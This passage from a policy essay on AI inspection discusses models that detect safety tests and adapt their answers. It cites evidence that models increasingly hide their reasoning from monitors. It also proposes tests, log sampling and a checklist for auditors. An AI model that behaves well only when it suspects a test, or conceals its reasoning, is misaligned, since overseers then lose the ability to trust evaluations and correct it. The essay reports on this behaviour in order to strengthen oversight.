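An AI model could behave differently under test without anyone designing it to. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended, in 96% of cases. That doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. But suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the runs it takes for real and in none where it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, it would take only 40 of 1,000 test runs for real. The inspectors would see misbehaviour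 twice on average, with a 13% chance of seeing none. In 1,000 runs of ordinary use, the same model would misbehave about 50 times.

Inspectors can't reliably solve this by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test, because a model may suspect a test without saying so. The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

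There is some direct evidence that models adapt to their audience. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August experiment in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, so they don't prove that safety tests are worthless, but a small average could still hide large changes on a few dangerous tasks.

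More realistic tests would help. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and inconsistent data or responses from simulated tools can reveal the test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The supervisor could reuse real past loan applications and send each version in a separate session so that the model never sees two side by side, though a payslip with a hidden instruction is harder to disguise.

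The inspectors should also compare their results with records of ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both have a point, so an inspection needs realistic tests for rare dangers and samples of real use to check that the tests are believable. If a model refuses to follow any odd payslip in testing but follows one in the bank's logs, the inspectors should trust the logs.

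### A checklist for legislators and auditors

A parliamentary committee or national audit office can check an inspectorate, even if it cannot test a model itself, by asking for evidence on each of the six tests and looking for the warning sign.

| Test | Evidence to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Share of planted faults that each team found, and of clean systems that it wrongly failed | No team has ever faced a planted fault, or every team always scores 100% |
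| Access | For each inspection, a list of what the inspectors requested and didn't get | Reports never mention a refusal or a redaction |
| Independence | Results of blind second inspections, with the name of whoever chose the second team | The company chose the inspector, or verdicts soften after the company comments |
| Speed | Days from a model's release to the first usable finding | Reports cover versions that companies no longer use |
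| Continuity | An old test, rerun by somebody who didn't build it | Only one person, or somebody who has left, knows how to run it |
| Legal authority | Dates on which the regulator ordered each serious repair and retested it | Serious findings stay open for months, or close on the company's word |

The skill test needs to cover the whole team. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team can't audit a development role it doesn't have itself. That may be too strict for a small regulator, but the committee could ask which parts of a system nobody on the team understands. Inspectors will find it hard to speed up by working harder, because quick model releases and high computing costs are already straining evaluators, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). An inspectorate that reports a finding late should say whether it was waiting for people, computers or the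 company.

The audit office should publish scores every year but keep the planted cases secret so it can reuse them. A team that fails should first get training and a second test. If it fails again, the regulator should stop it from issuing clean reports on that kind of system until it passes, and give the work to a team that has passed.
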